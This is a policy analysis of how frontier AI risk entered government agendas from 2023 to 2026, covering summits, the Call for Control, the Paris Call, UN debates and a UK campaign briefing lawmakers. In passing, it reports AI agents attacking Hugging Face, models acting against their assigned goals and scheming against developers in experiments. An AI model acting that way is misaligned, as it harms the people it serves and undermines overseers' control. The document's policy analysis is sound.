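Attention to AI first jumped in 2023. In May, hundreds of scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Digital Watch Observatory's *AI and Digital @ UNGA 78* counted 39 speeches that mentioned AI at the UN General Assembly in September, and attributed the increase mainly to the launch of ChatGPT. In November, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Computer Weekly reported that all 28 governments there and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.

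AI risk reached government agendas without a disaster. The closest thing to a focusing event was the release of ChatGPT, whose popularity made experts' older warnings easier to believe. The May 2023 statement on extinction risk probably gets too much credit for what followed, because Britain had already promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in April.

The summits' focus on safety did not last. The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, still dealt with safety, and 16 companies made voluntary commitments there. But President Emmanuel Macron wanted the Paris summit of February 2025 to convey optimism and opportunity instead of safety and risk management, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Britain had capped its summit at 100 people, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries, including China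 and India, signed a declaration calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI. The United States and Britain did not sign it. India organised the next summit, the AI Impact Summit of February 2026, around "people, planet and progress".

Kingdon's account explains this turn fairly well. The catastrophe that experts had warned about had not happened, Trump had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit, and governments wanted investment. However, the summits are a poor measure of how worried governments were, because each host chose the theme. France had its own AI company, Mistral AI, to promote, and a different host might have kept safety at the top of the programme.

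Baumgartner and Jones's account better fits what remained after the burst of attention in 2023. Britain kept the safety institute it set up that year, though it changed "safety" to "security" in the name in 2025. The institute ran the July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5, so the attention in 2023 had left behind a body that could produce new evidence three years later, after two summits on other themes.

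### From the break-ins to the Call for Control

The order of events in 2026 matters for working out what caused what. Most of the dates up to mid-September below come from NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic calls for companies to slow or suspend development |
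| 17 June | Macron urges stronger international regulation at the G7 summit in Évian |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| Late July | Sam Altman of OpenAI says developers may need to slow down voluntarily |
| Early August | The US government starts a voluntary security review of advanced models |
| 9 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for slower development, and his main rivals agree |
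| 21 September | Finland and Norway publish the Call for Control |
| 23 September | The UN Security Council discusses frontier AI; Australia discloses the Medicare breach |
| 9 November | Governments and companies sign the Paris Call |
| 23 November | The UN and Barbados hold the Bridgetown summit |

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. But Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details still had to be worked out.

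Nine days later Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The signatories make three requests, in the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
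2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). OpenAI's leaders had suggested something similar in May 2023, and testing and incident reporting are even older ideas. This supports Kingdon, since the signatories took proposals that specialists had been discussing for years and attached them to that summer's events.

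The Call is not binding. Its signatories did not create an agency or name the thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were all missing at the launch (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). In *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) report that when an interviewer asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change, he did not really dispute these limits. He said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it had, because a few companies in a few countries lead the research.

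Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights organisation in Berlin, told cash.ch (*Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*) that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He said the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws now and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions. That is a fair criticism of von der Leyen and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who both signed and have a large market behind them, though it applies less to Kenya, which could pass such a law but would struggle to collect the fines.

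### The Paris Call

France had not signed the Finnish-Norwegian text. On 9 November Macron produced his own, the Paris Call for AI Security, after a meeting of about 50 participants, many by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Britain and Sierra Leone attended, along with the US treasury secretary and executives from seven companies, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

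The main difference from the Call for Control is that companies signed too. Developers promised to publish what they know about their models' abilities, limits and risks, to let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and to build in ways of interrupting them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Both groups agreed to work on a common evaluation framework covering cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control, and to put the non-sensitive results in a public repository.

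The French presidency presented the declaration as the first to bring together companies' commitments to an international response. Sixteen companies had already made safety commitments in Seoul two years earlier, so the declaration is new mainly because governments and companies signed the same text. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions.

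In a later video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the text's principles before they could sell in a market, dpa-AFX reported. A government that required this would be making law, a much larger step than signing the text.

Both declarations stayed open to new signatories, so the number depends on the date:

| Declaration | Date in 2026 | Signatories |
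|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 21 September | 22 leaders from 20 countries |
| Call for Control | Shortly before 23 November | 32 states and the European Commission |
| Paris Call | 9 November | 6 states, plus companies and civil-society groups |
| Paris Call | Shortly before 23 November | 17 states and 10 AI developers |
| Paris Call | 23 November | 18 heads of state and government and 11 "AI leaders" |

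The count of 22 leaders from 20 countries comes from the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). There are more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. For the Paris Call, dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists the first six states to sign as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, so Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended without signing that day. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* gives the figures from shortly before the Bridgetown summit, and the last row is Macron's own count.

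### Counting speeches at the General Assembly

The most quoted evidence that AI risk has reached governments' agendas is a count of speeches. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies (a different Gill from the World Bank's economist), said that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. Other people counted too:

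| Year | Speakers who mentioned AI | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 | The UN envoy |
| 2022 | 5 | The Assembly's president |
| 2023 | 39 | Digital Watch Observatory |
| 2025 | Close to 50 | The UN envoy |
| 2026 | 122 | An analysis of the speeches that A News cited |
| 2026 | 128 | The Assembly's president |
| 2026 | 135 | The UN envoy |

The three figures for 2026 roughly agree, putting the share at between 63 and 70 per cent of the 194 delegations that spoke. The counts stayed near zero for five years, jumped after ChatGPT's release, grew slowly and then jumped much further, which is the pattern Baumgartner and Jones would expect. But different people produced the counts, perhaps by different rules, so the small changes mean little.

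Accounts conflict on whether more speakers raised AI than climate change in the UN General Assembly's general debate. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) quotes the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, as saying that more delegations spoke about AI. The next day his spokesperson said that nearly three-quarters of speakers had raised climate challenges and just over 60 per cent had mentioned AI, according to News' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026).

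A bigger problem is that leaders can mention AI without worrying about it. Trump said in his speech that his country "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI and would "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea was mainly concerned with who would benefit. The envoy himself put it more loosely in his interview with Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, as 135 countries that mentioned AI, "including its risks". The number that raised extreme AI risk must be lower, and nobody has published it.

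The LessWrong forum post *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI* collects every passage about AI from the 2023 debate at the UN General Assembly. According to the post, positions ranged from strong support for global action, in the speeches of Israel and Britain, to complete dismissal in Malta's.

The Security Council offers better evidence of serious attention because its meeting time is scarce. France, which held the presidency, convened a ministerial briefing on frontier AI there on 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The subject's move from technology ministries to the body that deals with wars is again what Baumgartner and Jones would predict. At the briefing, the American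 representative, Michael Kratsios, warned that such talks must not "drift toward global governance".

### What the Bridgetown summit asked for

The UN envoy told Goldberg that the summit arose from concern over incidents in which AI models had hacked websites and acted against the goals people had given them. Its organisers planned two round tables, one on managing risk and one on access to AI and the languages it works in. They did not intend to hold negotiations, and they left out military uses.

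Arab News reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", backed by independent oversight. At the closing press conference he made a milder request, calling on them to "begin discussions", which a government could do without agreeing to a framework.

Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what the framework should contain: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries to implement these measures. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) summarises Guterres's opening speech, in which he spoke of comparable assessments and common terminology, so that countries could understand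 each other's test results. He did not want every country to have identical rules.

The summit ended with a political appeal from the two hosts. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, the appeal included no firm funding pledges, even for the capacity-building fund Guterres had proposed, and there was no sign of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

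Kingdon's account suggests that AI may lose attention when Guterres, one of the most active policy entrepreneurs on the issue, leaves office at the end of December, just after launching a one-year task. Others may take over. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants AI at the forefront of the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. That year there will be a UN dialogue in May, a Swiss AI summit in June and the G20 summit in December. These meetings usefully give officials dates to prepare for, even if the next secretary-general cares more about something else.

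### What caused the change

Incidents, developers' warnings, advocacy and rising capability could each explain why governments paid attention in 2026, but they are hard to separate because they influenced one another. More capable models made the break-ins possible. Amodei then cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to improve itself as his two main reasons for wanting to slow down. Advocacy came partly from inside the companies, through the employees' petition and Coxon's resignation, which The Business Times credits with helping to bring anxiety about AI into the mainstream.

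The leaders give different reasons. Støre said that he and Stubb were responding to concerns from AI company representatives. The UN envoy cited the incidents, and the Call for Control mentions both. Politicians choose reasons that their audience will accept, so these statements deserve only modest weight.

Macron called for stronger regulation in June, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so that attack cannot have started his interest. Anthropic's first call to slow down also came before July. dpa's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026) reports that Macron's stated concern was AI's effect on democratic societies. By November he was asking companies to prepare for loss of control, so the break-ins may have changed what he was worried about.

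The Medicare breach is an odd focusing event. Thomas Birkland argued in *After Disaster* (1997) that such events have force partly because officials and the public learn of them at about the same time. The Australian government learned of the breach three months late. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September, two days after the Call for Control came out with his name on it. The breach may have influenced Albanese if he already knew, but it can hardly explain why the other 21 signed.

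At times, one of these causes was present without the others. In 2023, loud warnings without any serious incidents led to a summit, followed by two years of declining interest. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign. The New Delhi summit three months later kept to its theme, though its hosts had chosen that long before. Warnings and incidents may therefore be effective only in combination. But models were weaker on both occasions, and capability alone could explain the difference. Amodei's account supports that explanation. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he wrote that slowing down had made little sense to him in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently as agents.

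Researchers could collect better evidence. Norway and Finland give the public broad rights to see government documents, so a researcher could ask when officials began drafting the Call. If a draft existed before 12 September, the executives' joint appearance did not prompt the Call, and nine days is a short time to write a text and get 22 leaders to sign it. Researchers could also code the reasons leaders gave at the General Assembly and compare speeches from before and after Albanese's disclosure. They would have to allow for speaking order, since presidents usually go before ministers.

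Comparing countries would also help show what led governments to act. If incidents matter most, governments whose own systems were breached will have acted sooner than similar governments whose systems were not. Australia fits this pattern, since Information Age was describing the government's plans for an AI crackdown by November, but it is only one case. If the companies' warnings matter most, the governments that acted will be those whose leaders had met the executives, for instance at Évian. The effect of outside advocacy is easiest to see where campaigners briefed some lawmakers and not others, as in Britain.

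Until someone does this work, the most likely explanation is that AI's rising capability was the underlying cause, and that the break-ins made it visible to people who don't follow AI. The companies' warnings probably mattered most for timing. A prime minister who calls for control of an industry usually faces that industry's objections, but in September 2026 the leaders of the AI companies had just said much the same thing.

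### What the signatories have done since

Norway and South Africa both signed the Call for Control. Their records on the five tests of priority (an owner, a budget, staff, a legal duty and a risk-register entry) show that signing is little evidence that a government has made AI risk a priority.

Norway has made an agency responsible for at least part of AI risk. In the government's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, Karianne Tung, then the digitalisation minister, gave the national communications authority an important role in overseeing the EU's AI rules and dealing with other countries about them. That is a real commitment, but Tung made it before the Call, under a European law that Norway was adopting anyway. Norway's new efforts since September have been mostly diplomatic. It helped to launch the Call, signed the Paris Call on its first day and planned to send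 a minister to Bridgetown.

Norway's budget would not show much of the Call's influence yet. The government presents the next year's budget in early October, and the Call came out only about two weeks before that, when ministries had already settled nearly all of the spending. The October 2027 budget will be the first that officials could write from the start with the Call in mind.

South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, signed the Call as well. South Africa has not yet publicly tied any post, budget line or law to it. It would be unfair to call this a broken promise, since only two and a half months have passed and the national budget comes in February. But South Africa also signed the Élysée's February 2025 *AI Action Summit Declaration*, when the theme was open and inclusive AI. So did Norway, Singapore, Spain, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates, all of which went on to sign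 the Call for Control. Governments can evidently sign whatever text the current host proposes, as long as it requires nothing of them.

The Call does give South African officials grounds to ask for help. Its signatories, which include several rich governments, want countries in all regions to have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". A South African civil servant could ask Norway, which signed the Call, for an evaluator or the money to hire one, and Norway's response would be better evidence of its priorities than its signature.

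## What happens when campaigners brief lawmakers

Britain has the best-documented attempt to persuade politicians about AI risk one at a time. ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything). It started briefing members of the UK's legislatures in late 2024, when it had no contacts there. Leticia García Martínez, who leads the work, has described it in two public posts.

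García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, as she reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She met parliamentarians in 126 and only their staff in the other 14. MPs made up 42 per cent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 per cent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 per cent.

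### From a cold email to a signature

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) says she first looked for parliamentarians who already had an interest in AI. This was slow, so she began writing to others too, and more of them agreed to a 45-minute meeting than she had expected. When people did not reply she kept writing, and she says nobody got angry. Most of the parliamentarians she met had little other help with AI. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met knew AI mainly from occasional use of chatbots.

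She usually opened a briefing with the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its list of signatories. She had little authority of her own to claim that AI might kill everyone, but the list made parliamentarians want to know why the people building AI had signed. She could then explain that developers train AI models instead of programming them line by line, and so cannot fully predict what the models will do. She added an example, such as experiments in which models schemed against their developers, and brought newspaper articles and polls. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI, 87 per cent of respondents wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them.

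García Martínez then asked the lawmaker to support a short public statement. That was not always enough. One parliamentarian interrupted her to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Since then she has tried to mention practical next steps early in the meeting. A backbencher can ask a minister a question, speak in a debate, write an article or sign an amendment, but can't order a company to stop training a model. ControlAI held follow-up meetings to advise on these steps. García Martínez also tried to end each briefing by asking which colleague she should see next.

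### What the supporters agreed to

Supporters of the statement note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The supporters agree that specialised AI helps growth and public services, but say that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". They ask the UK to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful AI systems with binding rules.

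By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers who had met ControlAI had supported its statement, and by February 2026 more than 100 lawmakers had. Staffers and MPs who saw an early version had wrongly told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

But the statement is easier to sign than it looks. The sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, so a lawmaker can sign it without agreeing with them. The demand for regulation repeats a promise that the Labour government had already made. The strongest claim a supporter personally makes is that superintelligence would threaten security. A signature is therefore good evidence that a lawmaker is willing to discuss extreme AI risk in public, but poor evidence that they expect a catastrophe.

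### Safety in numbers

García Martínez says support grew slowly at first. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, because each was taking an unusual position almost alone. The total then rose steadily with the number of briefings until it reached 40 or 50. After that it grew faster, as supporters introduced colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs, and each new signature took less work.

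The published totals fit this account up to the end of 2025, but not afterwards:

| Date | Supporters |
|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 24, if one in three of just over 70 signed |
| December 2025 | Just over 100 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 |
| Late July 2026 | More than 125 |

The May 2026 total comes from an assessment by lgonza and a co-writer, and the July total from *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). ControlAI gained four or five supporters a month until May 2025, about 11 a month for the rest of that year, and about five a month in early 2026. García Martínez wrote in her later post that the message was spreading "faster and faster", which may have been true of speeches and articles even as signatures slowed. Perhaps the most sympathetic lawmakers had already signed, or ControlAI's staff had moved on to harder requests.

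Growth is faster in the middle because legislators wait for colleagues to sign first. Suppose 100 legislators privately accept the argument, but each will sign only after a certain number of colleagues have. If one would sign alone, another after one colleague, another after two, and so on, a single signature eventually brings in all 100. If the legislator who needed one colleague decides to wait for two, the total stops at one, even though the other 99 feel the same as before. A campaign can supply the missing signature by briefing a legislator personally.

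Lawmakers who sign a statement publicly make it less risky for others to join. A lawmaker who signs after 50 others is less likely to look eccentric, can point to a trusted colleague in the same party, and can expect others to share the criticism if a newspaper attacks the statement. However, later signatures are weaker evidence that the argument is persuasive, because some of the later signers are following their colleagues.

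Many supporters signed without being persuaded in a meeting. According to lgonza, about 48.5 per cent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting, up from one in three a year earlier. Even if that rate applied to all of the roughly 160 meetings, they would account for only about 78 of the roughly 125 signatures. The other 47 or so people signed by email or before their meeting began.

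### What Parliament and the government did

In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence. In one, a peer asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause extinction, to prevent its development in Britain and to champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened the other, on an international moratorium, by thanking ControlAI for its support. He then made the case publicly in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, citing warnings from the AI Security Institute and the head of MI5, which probably carry more weight with ministers than a campaign group's.

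In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Sobel had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, and it would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that on 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. AI agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, and ControlAI had a proposal ready when attention rose, as Kingdon's policy entrepreneur would.

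Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Their request was much stronger than the original statement, which does not mention a ban. In May, 93 supporters of that statement sat at Westminster, so if the same people signed both, most of those 93 were willing to go further.

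The government's replies were polite at first but later negative. In December 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In January a minister told the Lords about the AI Security Institute's work and up to £15 million in funding for research on keeping advanced AI controllable. In September the government declined to support Sobel's bill but left room for narrower measures (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

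The government also rejected the emergency shutdown power. A spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models at home would not stop people from developing or misusing them abroad. That is a good objection if the power is meant to prevent a global takeover, but it is less convincing if the power is meant to disconnect a system that is running in a British data centre and attacking British hospitals.

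On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that the Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

However, Burnham did not adopt ControlAI's main demand, a ban on superintelligence. The agreement he wants from the G20 in 2027 would instead keep humans in control of AI, make developers report risks and incidents, let independent experts check them, and keep AI out of the hands of bad actors.

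### How much the briefings caused

The evidence supports some parts of the success story about ControlAI much better than others. In that story, ControlAI briefed 126 parliamentarians, more than 100 signed, and the prime minister took charge of the issue within a year.

ControlAI's influence on what Parliament discussed is fairly clear, because other people's records confirm it. Hunt thanked ControlAI in the chamber, and the group's draft became Sobel's bill. Without ControlAI, Parliament would probably have debated superintelligence later or in less detail.

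The conversion rate is weaker evidence. People who accept a meeting about AI risk are more likely to be interested in it, and García Martínez does not report how many invitations she sent. If she wrote to 700 people to get the first 70 meetings, the one in three who signed after meeting her would be only one in 30 of those she contacted. Nobody has compared the people she briefed with similar parliamentarians she did not brief, so nobody knows how many would have signed anyway after reading the news.

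Both of her posts are also a campaigner's account of her own campaign. The assessment by lgonza is more systematic but not independent either. It comes from members of Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI could comment on the draft. The members disclose this and invite criticism.

ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year with roughly three staff working on Parliament, according to a comparison with eight other British campaigns. That is similar to the pace of the People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on EU membership and had well-connected founders and a sympathetic press. It is about twice the pace of Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill.

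Winning MPs' support quickly has not reliably led to legislation. Zero Hour has the support of 192 MPs, about four times as many as ControlAI had in May, yet lgonza credits only one campaign in the comparison with a new law, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. It got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which is a smaller commitment than ControlAI's statement, and the Climate Change Act followed in 2008. But it also had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations. ControlAI's supporters include about 46 of the 650 MPs, few enough for a government with a secure majority to ignore.

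According to the assessment, ControlAI must have been a major cause of the signatures, because no other country's legislators had acknowledged extinction risk so strongly. But Britain also hosted the first AI Safety Summit, has the AI Security Institute and is home to Google DeepMind. Canada is a better test. According to lgonza, one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers there in about nine months, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. This suggests that the method can work outside Britain, though nobody knows what would have happened in either country without it.

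The campaign's link to Burnham's announcement is the weakest. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office before he took over in July. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute and conversations with the heads of AI companies. An apparently AI-assisted cyberattack had also just knocked out services at the work and pensions ministry. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This suggests that the events of the summer and autumn influenced him more than a campaign that was nearly two years old did. Earlier briefings may still have made it easier for him to act, since he could expect support from several parties.

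A campaign could learn more at little cost by listing 200 legislators it has not yet contacted, inviting a random half to briefings now and the rest in six months, and counting how often each group raises AI risk in Parliament in the meantime. It would have to compare everyone invited, including those who declined, with everyone on the waiting list. Supporters would introduce some legislators on the waiting list to the campaign early, so the result would probably understate the effect of the briefings.

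### Briefing Congress

In May and June 2023, soon after ChatGPT made AI a political issue, one AI safety advocate held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in Washington. He found most of the staff curious and without fixed opinions. Many asked whether he had draft legislation. He did not, and concluded that he should have brought at least a one-page summary of his proposals from the start.

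The campaigner thought his main effect was to get staff to think more about AI risk and move it up their offices' priorities. Even that is hard to confirm, because staffers may have a hundred other priorities, each with its own lobbyists. A more experienced observer of Washington warned that many staffers are good at seeming to listen, and thought the relationships the campaigner had built were the more valuable result.

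ControlAI avoided part of this problem by asking for a public signature, which a polite listener can refuse. The 2023 meetings had no equivalent, so their success can't be measured the same way. Both accounts suggest that legislators want campaigners to bring something specific, such as a statement, a question for a minister or the text of a bill.

Later American accounts describe the same lack of basic knowledge. García Martínez quotes Mass_Driver, a pseudonymous advocate who met congressional offices in 2024 and 2025. Mass_Driver reports that at least five offices were very surprised that whistleblower laws did not protect employees of AI developers who report dangers, and that one member of Congress did not know that people cannot simply read how a language model works. The director of a local office asked for material explaining what a data centre was. These are anecdotes, but legislators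 need this basic knowledge to weigh the risk of losing control of AI.

### Three researchers for every advocate

Mass_Driver concluded from such meetings that American AI governance needs more advocates than researchers. In May 2025 he estimated that it had three researchers for every advocate. He thinks the central problem is that AI developers have bad private incentives. Another paper will not change those incentives, he argues, because lawmakers have to change them and most lawmakers will never read it.

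One objection is that advocates need specific policies to propose. In online discussions of the 2023 meetings, several researchers said that until recently the field had very few concrete requests to make of governments. One knew somebody who had been gaining influence in the US government but left to do research because people in the field could not tell them what to use that influence for. The congressional staff who asked for draft legislation had also found that concrete proposals were lacking.

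The ratio is also a poor guide by itself, because it compares numbers of people, while a funder needs to know what the next person would add. One good evaluation of a model can inform hundreds of briefings, so a field might sensibly employ more researchers than advocates. García Martínez, who agrees that advocacy urgently needs more money and people, says she would not put much emphasis on the ratio. She also disputes the idea that advocates merely repeat other people's research, because lawmakers' questions have forced her team to work on hard policy problems for months.

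Events in Britain give each side some support. ControlAI's staff got superintelligence into parliamentary debates, which research papers alone would probably not have done. But when Burnham explained why he was acting, he quoted the government's own researchers. Whom to hire next probably depends on the legislature. In one that nobody has briefed, a first advocate is likely to achieve more than another researcher. In Westminster, where more than 100 parliamentarians have signed and the government says it is considering narrower measures, the campaign may have more use for someone who can draft those measures well.

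### The other side's meetings

AI companies have far better access to ministers than campaigners do. From October 2024 to the end of 2025, the AI industry and its supporters had at least 530 recorded meetings with British ministers about AI, while ControlAI had about one, according to lgonza's count of official disclosures. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1, and Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings.

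These figures help to explain the government's slow response to ControlAI. The group's staff mainly briefed backbenchers and peers, while companies met the ministers who decide what goes into a government bill. The figures do not prove undue influence, since a technology minister has to talk to technology companies.

Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, by Mass_Driver's count. The total overstates their lobbying on AI, because Amazon's 126 lobbyists also work on subjects such as tax and deliveries. But an advocate who visits a congressional office once can expect some of these lobbyists to visit before and after.

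### The 2026 midterms

Companies and their critics also spent heavily on the US midterm elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two main networks wanted opposite things. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these totals, from a few days when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided:

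| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic and Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The side that wants more regulation spent more, partly with an AI company's money. Leading the Future has the better success rate, but it gave much of its support to candidates in safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost.

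Both networks preferred primaries, where fewer people vote and money can make an unknown candidate familiar. The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost in June. His loss is weak evidence that writing an AI law is politically dangerous for legislators elsewhere, because the better-funded side lost that race, and Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote sweeping AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in November.

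In South Carolina, two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, interpret the Democrats' victory as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry. They may be right, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out.

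More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't distinguish people who fear losing control of AI from people who object to a data centre near their homes. The result also hasn't settled what Congress will do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that some incoming committee leaders have been lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they want to keep the subject for their own committees.

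### Honest persuasion

A briefing is supposed to persuade lawmakers by giving them reasons, unlike election money, which works on their fear of losing. The person giving the briefing therefore has obligations to the lawmaker, particularly one with no staff who could check the claims.

García Martínez's rule is to give every party the same message. She had expected meetings with Conservative and Labour politicians to feel quite different, but a lawmaker's background mattered more than party, for instance whether they had studied computer science, worked on environmental problems or had a child in the technology industry. She advises, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat," and thinks that an advocate who changes the message to please one party loses everyone's trust once people compare what they were told.

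There is a reasonable case for some tailoring. Members of a defence committee and a health committee have different jobs, so it would be odd to give both the same example. García Martínez chooses explanations that she thinks will suit the person she is talking to. The examples can change as long as the conclusions, the probabilities and the request stay the same. Experiments can help campaigners find the most persuasive wording, but they may not be able to use it honestly.

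Emphasis is harder to judge. The advocate who met congressional staff in 2023 was open about loss of control, but he usually mentioned it in a longer list of dangers instead of leading with it. That made the conversation easier, but it could also have left a staffer thinking that loss of control was a side issue, when it was a large part of why people like him were in Washington. He later decided that advocates should put more emphasis on sudden leaps in AI capability and on AI that automates AI research.

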